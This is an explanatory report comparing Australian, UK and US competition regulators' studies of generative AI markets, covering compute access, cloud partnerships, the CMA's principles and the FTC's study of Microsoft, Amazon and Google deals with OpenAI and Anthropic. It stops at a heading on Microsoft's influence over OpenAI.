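# The ACCC's Digital Platform Services Inquiry on Generative AI, Compared with UK and US Competition Inquiries

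## The AI supply chain and the three regulators

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a user's prompt. Between 2023 and 2025, three competition regulators studied whether a few large technology companies could come to control it: the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). These agencies enforce the law against anticompetitive conduct and mergers, but they can also study a market without accusing anyone of an offence, as all three did with AI.

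The three regulators were already familiar with the companies at issue. In its update paper *AI Foundation Models* (2024), the CMA pointed to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, which held strong positions in older digital markets and were now active at several stages of AI production. Whether that is a problem depends on how the stages are connected.

### The three layers of the stack

The final report of the ACCC's *Digital platform services inquiry* (2025) divides the generative AI stack into three layers. The bottom layer, infrastructure, consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and the cloud services through which companies rent out computing power. The middle layer consists of foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.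 The top layer consists of applications, the products people use, such as the ChatGPT app or the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's office software.

Many application companies have no model of their own. The ACCC found that eight of the ten most popular AI chatbot apps on Australian phones in October 2024 ran wholly or partly on OpenAI's models. An application company can connect its product to someone else's model through a programming interface (API), download an open model from a free repository such as Hugging Face, or use a cloud provider's model catalogue. Amazon has Bedrock, Google has Model Garden, and Microsoft has a catalogue on its Azure cloud. Cloud providers therefore distribute finished models as well as supplying the computing power that goes into them.

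Some companies operate at every layer, which economists call vertical integration. Google designs its own AI chips, rents them out through its cloud, trains Gemini on them and builds Gemini into its search engine. Others work across layers through partnerships, long-term deals in which a large company gives an AI developer money or computing power in return for rights such as equity, revenue or access to models, without buying the developer. In other cases, separate companies supply the computing power, the model and the application.

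### What goes into a foundation model

A developer needs data, expertise and computing power, which the regulators call compute.

Data matters most in pre-training, the first stage and the one that uses the most computing power, when the developer trains the model on a very large body of material so that it learns patterns without explicit instruction. The developer then fine-tunes the model with smaller, more carefully chosen datasets and human feedback on its answers. A company that already runs a search engine or a video site has its own material to draw on, which gives the large platforms an advantage, though its size is hard to estimate. A newcomer has to find data elsewhere. The CMA's update paper lists several ways to do this, including licensing deals with publishers and online forums and the use of synthetic data, which is generated by software.

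Few people have the expertise to train a leading model, and employers compete to hire them. The CMA cites press reports that OpenAI offered Google's researchers as much as $10 million a year.

The competition argument depends most on compute. Ordinary processors cannot feasibly train or run large generative AI models, so developers use accelerator chips, most often graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. When the ACCC wrote, estimates of Nvidia's share of the world supply of AI chips ranged from 70% to 95%. Its newest GPUs cost between US$30,000 and US$40,000 each, and by October 2024 the company had sold its next twelve months of production. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, so developers who have built on it have a reason to keep using them. Designing a single version of a rival chip reportedly costs about US$500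 million, not including the accompanying software.

Developers still need compute after training a model, because the model has to run each time it answers a user's prompt, a process called inference. A developer whose product succeeds therefore needs more compute each month.

### Why most developers rent

There are three ways to get compute on this scale. A company can build its own AI data centre, which needs thousands of accelerator chips, along with faster networking, more cooling and far more electricity than a standard data centre. The ACCC names Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Samsung among the small number of companies that do so. A developer may instead get time on a public supercomputer, often free under a research grant. Hugging Face built its BLOOM model on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French state. Public supercomputers suit research projects better than commercial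 services with millions of daily users.

Developers without their own data centres rent computing power from a cloud provider. They can pay the on-demand rate, commit for several years at a lower rate, or enter a partnership. The world's three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all have their own foundation models, so these developers often buy their most important input from a competitor.

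A leading developer can evidently find an alternative to the big three. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a joint venture with Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, which planned to spend US$100 billion immediately and a further US$400 billion over four years on new data centres. A start-up is unlikely to be able to fund a project of that size.

### A worked example of foreclosure

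Foreclosure means preventing a rival from competing or making it harder for it to compete, for example by withholding an input. Some invented figures illustrate when this might be profitable.

Suppose a developer rents all its compute from one cloud provider for $100 million a year, of which the provider keeps $30 million as profit. The developer's customers pay it $200 million a year. The provider also sells its own model and keeps 50 cents of each dollar in sales after costs.

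Now suppose the provider refuses to renew the contract, and the developer shuts down because it can't get compute elsewhere. The provider loses $30 million in profit on compute. It would earn that back if $60 million of the developer's sales moved to the provider's own model. The refusal is profitable if more than that amount, which is 30% of the developer's former sales, moves to the provider.

The theory can fail in several ways. If the developer can move to another cloud in a few weeks, the provider loses a customer and gains nothing. If most of the developer's customers would switch to a third company's model, the provider also loses. The provider may also own a stake in the developer, in which case it would be damaging its own investment.

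A provider has subtler options than outright refusal. It could raise the developer's price, offer it older chips, or give its own engineers priority for new ones, all while still collecting rent from the developer. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from an ordinary chip shortage.

The regulators repeatedly discuss two related practices, tying and self-preferencing. Tying means selling one product only together with another, as when a company sells its office software only to customers who also take its AI assistant. Self-preferencing means favouring one's own product over rivals' on a platform one controls. A cloud provider might give its own model the best position in its catalogue. When the Australian report came out, Startup Daily highlighted the ACCC's concern that the major cloud providers could bundle or favour their own cloud and AI services.

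To judge whether any of this is happening or is likely to happen, a regulator needs to know contract terms, profit margins and the cost of switching. Companies do not usually publish this information, so a regulator's power to compel them to hand it over is important.

### Three instruments

The Australian inquiry started first. On 10 February 2020, according to the ACCC's *Digital platform services inquiry 2020-25* page, the government directed the regulator to examine markets for digital platform services, which included search engines, social media, private messaging, content aggregators, media referral and online marketplaces. The Treasurer, Australia's finance minister, signed the direction nearly three years before the release of ChatGPT, and it does not list generative AI. But it also covered data storage and processing by platform companies, and it required the ACCC to consider technological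 change and the platforms' moves into new services. The ACCC presumably relied on these provisions to add cloud computing and generative AI to its tenth and last report.

The legal basis for the ACCC's inquiry is Part VIIA of the Australian Government's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (2024), which has the rather misleading title "Prices surveillance". The person chairing an inquiry may summon witnesses and take evidence on oath. The ACCC's chair may also send a company a written notice demanding information or documents, with at least 14 days to reply, and a company that refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. In an inquiry of this sort, the notice must relate to a kind of supply that the ACCC is examining, and Part VIIA's definition of supply generally excludes supplies outside Australia. A contract under which one American company sells another compute in an American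 data centre therefore seems to be at the limit of this power, if not beyond it.

An inquiry under Part VIIA ends in a report to the minister, not an order against a company. The closest it comes to a direct constraint is a temporary limit on price rises, which applies only where the inquiry concerns named suppliers, and the Treasurer's direction ruled that out. The ACCC could recommend new law and, if it found a breach, bring a separate enforcement case. The *Digital markets competition enforcement guide*, from the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes that inquiries may lead to such cases. According to the ACCC's *March 2025 final report* (2025) page, an issues paper inviting submissions came out on 25 July 2024, and the report was published on 23 June 2025, almost three months after the deadline for giving it to the Treasurer.

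The CMA opened its review of foundation models on 4 May 2023 and did not need a minister's direction to do so. It acted under section 5 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which gives it a general function of gathering information about markets but no power to compel answers. It could have compelled them in a formal market study but chose not to conduct one, so the update paper relies on the agency's own research and on engagement with stakeholders. The CMA published its first report on 18 September 2023, the update on 11 April 2024 and a longer technical report on 16 April 2024.

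The review gave the CMA no power to impose a remedy either. To do that, the CMA would have had to open a merger inquiry, a market investigation or an enforcement case. Since January 2025, it has also been able to give a company strategic market status, which allows the CMA to set rules for that company's conduct in a particular digital activity.

The FTC studied the narrowest subject of the three regulators and had the strongest power to obtain information about it. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to file written reports and answer specific questions without accusing them of breaking the law. According to the FTC's announcement of the results, it sent such orders in January 2024 to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The orders concerned Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships that Amazon and Alphabet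 each had with Anthropic. FTC staff published their report in January 2025, using information available to them up to September 2024 and public material after that. The report's stated purpose was to inform the agency, the public and policymakers. To change or undo a deal, the FTC would have had to open a separate investigation and bring a case.

| | ACCC | CMA | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The Treasurer, by formal direction | The CMA itself | The FTC itself |
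| Subject | Digital platform services; generative AI in the final report | Foundation models | Three AI partnerships |
| Power to compel information | Documents, information and testimony, within the inquiry's scope | None under the general review function | Written reports and answers from the companies under order |
| Direct remedy | No; recommendations to government | No; separate proceedings necessary | No; separate proceedings necessary |
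| Main dates | February 2020 to June 2025 | May 2023 to April 2024 | January 2024 to January 2025 |

The ACCC had the power to demand documents, but its chart of which companies operate at which layer of the stack relies on publicly available information as at February 2025. The FTC sent its orders to the parties to the deals it was studying. Its report is therefore better evidence on the terms of those deals, but the Australian and British reports cover far more of the industry.

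### The market in late 2026

The market has changed since the regulators described it. When the ACCC finished its report in March 2025, the newest models it listed included OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3. In a follow-up snapshot published later that year, the ACCC reported further advances in AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little human input) and heavy investment at every level of the supply chain.

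As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. Nvidia is still the leading supplier of AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are still the largest cloud providers. However, the market shares, chip prices and waiting times in the three regulators' reports date from 2023 to early 2025.

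## The UK reviews of foundation models and the joint statements

The CMA opened its review in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT was released. In their foreword to the launch document, Sarah Cardell, the agency's chief executive, and Marcus Bokkerink, then its chair, wrote that the early internet had also produced a burst of new companies, but that such periods can end with fewer companies holding market power. They wanted to settle on principles for AI while the market was still forming.

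The review had three themes: the barriers facing companies that want to build foundation models, the effect of the models on other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection. The CMA left employment, data protection, copyright and the risks of artificial general intelligence to other authorities. It also set aside the supply of AI chips and the effect of AI on publishers, both of which it took up later.

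The CMA relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. It read existing research, held meetings, invited written submissions, and sent short information requests to AI developers, their suppliers and customers, investors and academics. It had engaged with more than 70 stakeholders by September, according to *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, the press release for its first report. It did not plan to publish summaries of their evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell which points came from the large platforms and which from their competitors.

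The first report presented good and bad outcomes as equally possible. The CMA expected effective competition to bring better products, easier access to information, scientific and medical advances, and lower prices. Foundation models might also help a wider range of companies challenge market leaders. If competition was weak, or developers ignored consumer law, people could face large amounts of false information and AI-enabled fraud. In the longer term, a few companies could use the models to gain or entrench market power, and then charge high prices or neglect quality.

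### From curiosity to "real concerns"

Cardell took a harder line in a speech in Washington on 11 April 2024, the day the update paper came out. The CMA quoted her as saying, "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns." The law firm Linklaters, in *Oops AI did it again* (2024), called this a significant change in tone from the first report, which had stressed wanting to "guide not force" the market.

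The update paper describes developments in the seven months since the first report. Google had built Gemini into its Workspace office software, and Microsoft had added Copilot to Office and Windows. Microsoft had also hired the chief executive and other staff of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own models. Advanced chips were still scarce. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that 31% of British adults and 79% of 13- to 17-year-olds had tried a generative AI tool, so the way companies built AI into everyday products already affected many people.

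The same paper also included some evidence of competition. By a Stanford count, developers had released more than 120 foundation models since September 2023, bringing the known total to over 330. Google and Anthropic claimed that their models matched or beat GPT-4 on some tests. Intel, AMD and the big cloud providers were releasing or announcing alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

The CMA accepted that developers were competing hard, but doubted that this would last, because a few established companies controlled both important inputs and the products through which most people would use AI. Those companies also had a motive to interfere with competition, since AI threatened their older businesses. The number of models isn't enough to show whether competition will last, because hundreds of developers may still depend on the same three clouds to train their models and the same few phones, search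 engines and office suites to reach users.

### Three linked risks

The CMA's first concern was that companies could restrict rivals' access to compute, data or expertise. In the previous section's worked example, the cloud provider's motive was to win the developer's customers. The CMA added another motive: protecting an existing business. An independent model might become the basis of a new search engine or office suite, and a company that dominates search has reason to prevent that even if it sells few AI subscriptions.

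This makes a refusal to supply more likely to be profitable. In the earlier example, the provider lost $30 million a year in profit by cutting off the developer, and needed to capture 30% of the developer's former sales to break even. If cutting off the developer also protects $15 million a year in search profits, the provider needs to recover only the other $15 million from its own model. That takes $30 million in sales, or 15% of what the developer used to sell.

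Even when rivals can build models, a company can also make it hard for them to reach users. The devices, search engines and office software people already have influence which AI services they use. A company that controls one of these products can pre-install its own assistant, bundle it with other software or make it work better than a rival's. The CMA's examples were Copilot and Google's AI answers in search, though it acknowledged that integration can improve a product.

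Exclusive access to a leading model could make this problem worse. A company might use the model to strengthen a product that collects a lot of data, then use the data to improve the model further, leaving rivals behind on both. The CMA also thought the model catalogues on Amazon's and Google's clouds might one day give the two companies control over distribution, but the catalogues were still fairly new in 2024.

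Partnerships can reinforce both kinds of power. A cloud provider that funds a developer may gain influence over a potential competitor, or get the developer's models on better terms than anyone else. The CMA worried that large companies would use such deals to neutralise threats before anyone knew how serious they were, and that they might have structured some deals to stay outside merger control. It said it would be more concerned if a partner already had power over a key input or a market where companies could deploy the model, if the model was highly capable, or if one partner gained influence over the other's decisions.

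The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Its chart shows only those with developers of foundation models. The count measures how closely connected the industry had become, but it is little evidence of harm. The arrangements cited elsewhere in the paper range from Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic to the listing of Cohere's models on Google's cloud marketplace, and they plainly differ in importance. The CMA wrote that partnerships may be essential to an independent developer's success and that each one needs its own assessment.

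The potential damage depends on whether AI markets tip, meaning that a leader's advantage grows with its size until rivals can no longer catch up. The CMA named large datasets, personalisation and network effects (where a service becomes more useful as more people join) as possible causes of tipping, but did not claim that every AI market has these features.

### Six principles

The CMA's general response was a list of principles that it urged companies to follow. The September 2023 draft had seven principles, and the April 2024 final version had six.

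| Principle | September 2023 draft | April 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ready access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions | Adds that powerful partnerships and integrated companies should not reduce others' ability to compete |
| Diversity | A lasting variety of business models, both open and closed | Extends to types of model and ways of releasing them |
| Choice | Businesses can decide how to use models | Businesses and consumers can choose, and can switch without lock-in |
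| Flexibility | Freedom to switch models or use several | No longer a separate principle; switching comes under choice |
| Fair dealing | No anticompetitive self-preferencing, tying or bundling | Adds that companies should not use integration or partnerships to insulate themselves from competition |
| Transparency | Information about the risks and limits of AI-generated content | Information about the benefits and risks of AI products |
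| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for what their models tell consumers | Every company in the supply chain takes responsibility for what it controls |

Most of the new wording on competition is about partnerships and vertical integration. On the consumer side, the CMA had noticed businesses arguing that they were not responsible for information that AI tools on their own websites gave customers, and it cited an airline whose chatbot had given a passenger bad advice.

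The update paper's main claims are about what large companies "could" or "may" do, and it identifies no company that had withheld compute from a rival. One objection is that a regulator acting on such claims may deter the investment that start-ups need. Cardell's answer drew on the CMA's experience of older digital markets, where a few platforms had become dominant, and she said the agency was "determined to apply the lessons of history". The CMA also conceded that burdensome regulation could favour large companies because only they could afford to comply.

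Cardell's answer is a better argument for watching the market closely than for intervening in it. In the review itself, the CMA did little more than monitor the market. It promised a paper on AI chips and a further update in autumn 2024, but the review's case page lists nothing after April 2024.

### The joint statement of July 2024

On 23 July 2024, Cardell signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) with Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, Jonathan Kanter of the US Department of Justice and Lina Khan of the FTC. The ACCC did not sign it. The statement lists three risks in the same order as the CMA had in April: concentrated control of key inputs, the extension of existing market power into AI, and arrangements between companies that could amplify both.

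The joint statement's wording on inputs is slightly milder than the CMA's. The CMA had warned that companies might restrict access to "shield themselves from competition", which attributes a motive to them. The joint statement says that a small number of companies could be in a position to exploit bottlenecks, which might be true even of a company that has no plan to do so. The two texts are very close on partnerships. The CMA had feared that incumbents would "quash" competitive threats, and the joint statement uses "undermine or coopt" instead.

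The statement went further than the CMA in considering the people whose work is used to train AI. The CMA's review a year earlier had excluded the effect on publishers. If only a few companies buy content, they can push down the price they pay for it, an ability economists call monopsony power. The officials also warned that competitors could use algorithms to fix prices or share sensitive information, a concern that extends well beyond generative AI.

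The officials proposed three principles. Fair dealing means that companies with market power should not use tactics that exclude rivals. Interoperability means that AI products and their inputs should work with one another, and the officials promised to look closely at any claim that this requires sacrificing privacy or security. Choice means that customers should have diverse products and business models to choose from and should not become locked in. This principle also covers investments and partnerships, which should not sidestep merger enforcement or give incumbents undue influence over newcomers.

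Fair dealing and choice match the CMA's principles of the same names, and choice covers much of what the CMA had called diversity. The CMA had not listed interoperability as a separate principle. The four authorities left out the CMA's access principle, although it applies most directly when a cloud provider refuses to rent out compute. Interoperable software is of little use to a developer if the supplier won't rent out the chips it runs on. The authorities may have found access harder to agree on because American courts rarely require a company to supply its competitors.

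The joint principles do not include transparency or accountability either, but Vestager and colleagues addressed similar concerns in a separate passage on consumers. They warned that companies might use consumers' data deceptively to train models, or expose a business customer's secrets by training on its data. They also wanted people to know when a product they buy or use relies on AI. The passage commits only the CMA, the Department of Justice and the FTC, the authorities with consumer protection powers.

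The statement is not binding. The officials wrote that their decisions would remain "sovereign and independent", and promised only to share their understanding of the issues and to use their existing powers where appropriate. Kanter, Khan and Vestager had all left office by the end of January 2025, and Cardell was the only signatory still in post in autumn 2026. The text does not commit their successors, and it is unclear how far those successors still share its approach.

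The competition authorities of the G7 countries and the European Commission returned to the subject at a summit in Rome in October 2024. Their communiqué raised similar concerns about control of inputs and the power of established platforms. Its principles are closer to the CMA's than those in the July statement were, because they include fair access, transparency and accountability alongside choice and interoperability. Like the July statement, the communiqué is not binding. The ACCC was not a party to it because Australia is not a member of the G7.

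### Binding rules for search, but not for compute

By September 2026 the CMA had made three designations of strategic market status: Google in search, and Apple and Google each in mobile platforms. None is specifically for foundation models, so the CMA can use them to regulate generative AI only where it forms part of a designated activity.

The CMA has gone furthest in search. Its October 2025 decision to designate Google covered the AI Overviews that appear above search results and the conversational AI Mode, but not the separate Gemini assistant. On 3 June 2026 the CMA used its new powers to order Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search, a subject it had left out of its 2023 review. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that publishers who opt out keep their search ranking and that Google will offer the controls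 worldwide. Without the ranking protection, a publisher that relies on Google for readers could hardly opt out.

In September 2026, the CMA (2026) proposed another rule, this time to help Google's competitors reach users. Google would have to offer people a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and then prompt them once a year to choose a default. AI assistants could be among the options if they met technical and security requirements. The CMA pointed to the growing use of ChatGPT and Perplexity for search. Any service on the list would have to credit publishers' content fairly. According to its *Google's general search services* (2026) page, the CMA published the consultation responses on 26 October and expected to decide by the end of the year.

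The CMA has so far been more cautious about AI on phones. Its *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets* page describes plans to monitor the adoption of AI on Apple's and Google's mobile platforms and consider whether it needs to act. The CMA's current work on those platforms mostly concerns payments, browsers, app stores and connected devices. Apple has voluntarily committed to let developers request access to functions of its system. This commitment is not specific to AI, but it could help a rival AI assistant.

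Cloud computing most directly affects the supply of compute. The CMA began a full market investigation of cloud services in October 2023 and published its final decision on 31 July 2025. According to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance*, the CMA found that AI had so far had only a limited influence on competition between clouds, but expected that influence to grow. The investigation recommended that the CMA prioritise strategic market status investigations into Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest providers, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* page.

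On 31 March 2026, instead of opening those investigations, the CMA's board accepted commitments from both companies on interoperability and on egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out of a cloud. The commitments are non-binding, as Tech Policy Press noted in *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, called the decision a surprise and expected it to raise questions about whether the CMA was making enough use of its new powers.

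Lower egress fees help an AI developer that can switch to another cloud provider, but they don't require a provider to rent scarce chips to that developer or treat it as well as the provider's own engineers. In October 2026 the CMA concluded that further steps could improve customers' choice, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026) page. The following month it began collecting evidence on how cloud developers manage user access and use Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. It still has not set a binding rule on access to compute.

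The board decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, and the CMA opened the case on 14 May 2026. In its *Invitation to comment*, the CMA argued that the UK would gain most from AI assistants that integrate easily with the systems organisations already use. On 16 October it proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status. The proposal covers operating systems for personal computers and servers, office suites, security software and databases (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*). The CMA also plans to examine whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools and whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms, a concern it had raised in April 2024.

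Designation would not mean that Microsoft had broken the law, and the CMA would still have to consult on specific rules before imposing any. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) page gives 13 February 2027 as the statutory deadline for the final decision.

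## The US study of AI partnerships and the UK merger reviews

The FTC and the CMA both examined OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google. The FTC studied how the contracts worked, while the CMA asked whether any of the deals gave the larger company enough control to count as a merger under UK law. The CMA asked the same about Microsoft's dealings with two smaller developers, Mistral AI and Inflection AI.

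The FTC's orders of January 2024 required the five companies to hand over their agreements, explain the strategy behind them and supply their internal analyses of the effect on competition. Staff in the agency's Office of Technology presented the results on 17 January 2025 in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. To protect trade secrets, they blacked out parts of the text and often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain feature without naming it. They did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

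### What the contracts contained

Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The total was $24.3 billion, which the FTC described as "more than $20 billion" in its blog post on the study. FTC staff took these sums from company statements and press reports. The compelled documents mostly added detail about the terms.

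The cloud providers received equity or a right to profits, along with a share of some of the developers' revenue. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights, and Microsoft could reportedly take no more than $92 billion in profit from OpenAI. Some of the companies recognised internally that the cloud provider might buy the developer outright, although others were less receptive to the idea.

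The providers also gained some say in how the developers ran their businesses. At least one deal let the provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one director sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. FTC staff noted that companies used these rights to very different degrees.

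Some partnership terms restricted where a developer could do business. Microsoft, for example, had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. Another partnership, or possibly the same one, had a parity clause that required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold directly. The developer could not launch a new model through its own API first or reserve a better version for its direct customers, which removed an obvious way to win business from its partner's cloud.

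The developers also promised to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, an arrangement the staff called circular spending. According to press reports, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested. OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft was reportedly in the billions.

Circular spending makes an investment cheaper than it looks. Suppose, as in the first section's example, that a provider invests $4 billion, the developer spends all of it on the provider's cloud, and the provider keeps 30% of cloud revenue as profit. Supplying the compute costs the provider $2.8 billion, so that is its net cost for a $4 billion stake. One provider noted internally that it would lose little even if its partner ran out of money, because it could use the extra data-centre capacity itself or rent it to someone else.

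At least one company had said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud contract. But the staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. The first reason one provider listed for its partnership was the chance of a large cloud commitment.

In return, the developers received discounted computing power, help from the provider's engineers, and access to its business customers. Some discounts were much larger than the advertised ones. But the FTC had not asked what other big customers negotiated in private, so it could not tell whether the developers received special treatment.

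Finally, the partners shared much information. Providers gained access to the developers' models, research methods and confidential finances, and at least one deal placed engineers from one company inside the other. The partners also worked together on the providers' own AI chips. One provider hoped this would stop a major developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips.

### Three possible harms

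In section 5 of the report, the staff discussed three ways the partnerships might harm competition. They called these "areas to watch" and wrote that measuring the actual effect would require evidence from other companies.

The first concern is that rival developers might lose access to compute and talent. Compute was scarce. One provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs. In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods, and developers reported waiting months for chips on the major clouds.

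The staff inferred that a provider might withhold compute from its partner's rivals, but they described no case in which one had done so. The complaints from start-ups are weak evidence of foreclosure, because a provider that is short of chips may well favour its biggest customers even if it owns no shares in them. The staff also inferred that spending commitments could keep rival clouds from winning the largest AI customers, which would make it harder for those clouds to grow.

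The evidence on talent came mostly from outside the three partnerships. Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive, Google had brought back the founder of Character.AI, and Amazon had recruited the head of Adept, in each case through a deal with the start-up. The staff left open whether the partnerships themselves would concentrate talent in a few firms.

The evidence that developers would find it difficult to switch clouds was firmer, because the contracts included spending commitments and exclusivity terms. Developers also faced technical obstacles. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that has written software for those chips has to replace both the chips and the cloud if it leaves. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after the partnership began.

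The staff inferred that these costs could turn the developers into captive customers. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since its commitments limited its freedom but it was still buying compute from both Amazon and Google.

The last concern was that providers would get information their competitors could not. The staff saw plenty of evidence that partners shared sensitive information. One provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. At least one had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to use that output to train its own. At least one regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

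These documents show that some providers meant to learn from their partners to compete in the same market, but not that competition suffered as a result. The developers had agreed to share much of this information in exchange for money and compute, and a provider that learns to build a good model becomes another competitor. The risk is greater for developers who had no such agreement. All three providers sell other companies' models through their clouds, and at least one made business decisions using data on how often customers chose its own models over others.

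### Where the commissioners disagreed

The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to let the staff publish the report. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC's press release that the report showed how AI partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to part of the report, and each joined the other's statement.

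In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication because Congress, state officials and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. He thought the company documents added valuable detail and the description of the AI supply chain might also be useful. He dissented only from section 5, which he called speculation. The study had taken less than a year and covered three partnerships among five companies, so in his view it could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even the partnerships themselves. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

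In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) valued the report for its more detailed picture of a few important deals but rejected section 5 for the same reasons as Ferguson. She also proposed that future work examine whether contracts between cloud providers and AI developers might include terms that restrict free speech in consumer products.

Both commissioners thought the partnerships were open to suspicion. Ferguson wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the large technology companies' dominance, and that the FTC had to make sure those companies did not control AI developers to weaken that challenge. He also feared that hasty regulation would stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

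Ferguson's criticism of the predictions is fair, and the staff had made much the same point about the limits of their study. But section 5 also contains evidence that a reader who followed his advice would miss, such as the internal complaints about GPU shortages and the account of OpenAI's slow move to Microsoft's cloud.

### The CMA's merger reviews

UK merger law covers more than full takeovers. The lowest level of control that counts is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without dictating it. The next level is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy, and the highest is legal control. A move from one level to a higher one can count as a new merger.

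The deal must also be large enough. When the CMA reviewed the Anthropic partnerships, either the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million or the two companies together had to account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service in the UK. The CMA also has only four months from a deal's completion, or from notice of the material facts if that comes later, to refer the deal for an in-depth investigation. A deal's effect on competition decides the outcome only if the deal passes these tests.

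The CMA issued decisions on five AI deals between May 2024 and March 2025. It could compel the companies to provide documents in these cases, unlike in its general review of foundation models.

| Deal | Decision | Outcome | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No jurisdiction | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Jurisdiction, then clearance | Hiring the team counted as a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
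| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | No jurisdiction | Turnover and share of supply too low; influence left undecided |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No jurisdiction | No material influence; turnover too low; share of supply left undecided |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No jurisdiction | Material influence since 2019, but no later move to de facto control |

The Mistral case was the simplest. The CMA opened its formal inquiry one day and closed it the next, according to its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) page. Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* explains that Microsoft's agreements with Mistral were too small to make the French developer dependent on it. The case still mattered for later ones because the CMA set out how a contract might give one company material influence over another. According to the law firm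 Weil, the CMA had previously looked for such influence mainly in minority shareholdings. A developer that depends on one company for compute or distribution may have to take that company's wishes into account even if the company owns no shares in it.

Inflection was the only case in which the CMA went on to assess competition. Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two co-founders, and licensed its technology, but had not bought the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats this as a merger because the team's know-how was at the core of the business. The CMA considered that hiring a team with relevant know-how might qualify even without any other assets, which could make it harder for companies to avoid merger control by hiring a business's staff instead of buying it.

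The CMA counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's chatbots to reach the 25% share of supply, reasoning that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Inflection's own chatbot, Pi, added between zero and five percentage points. Pi had few UK users and had not sustained any growth, and competitors could easily copy its features. The CMA therefore found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

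The two Anthropic cases involved similar rights but ended on different grounds. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a $4 billion investment, convertible into non-voting shares, with non-exclusive agreements on compute and distribution. Amazon could also advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, it had the right to hear first about any potential change of control so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA never decided whether these arrangements amounted to material influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was too low and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies reached a combined 25% share of supply.

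The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concludes that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares, had no board seat, and had a right to be consulted that other investors shared. The CMA considered these facts together with Google's role as a supplier of compute, distribution and money. Google had acquired some of its rights in a side letter first signed in October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's deal.

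### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

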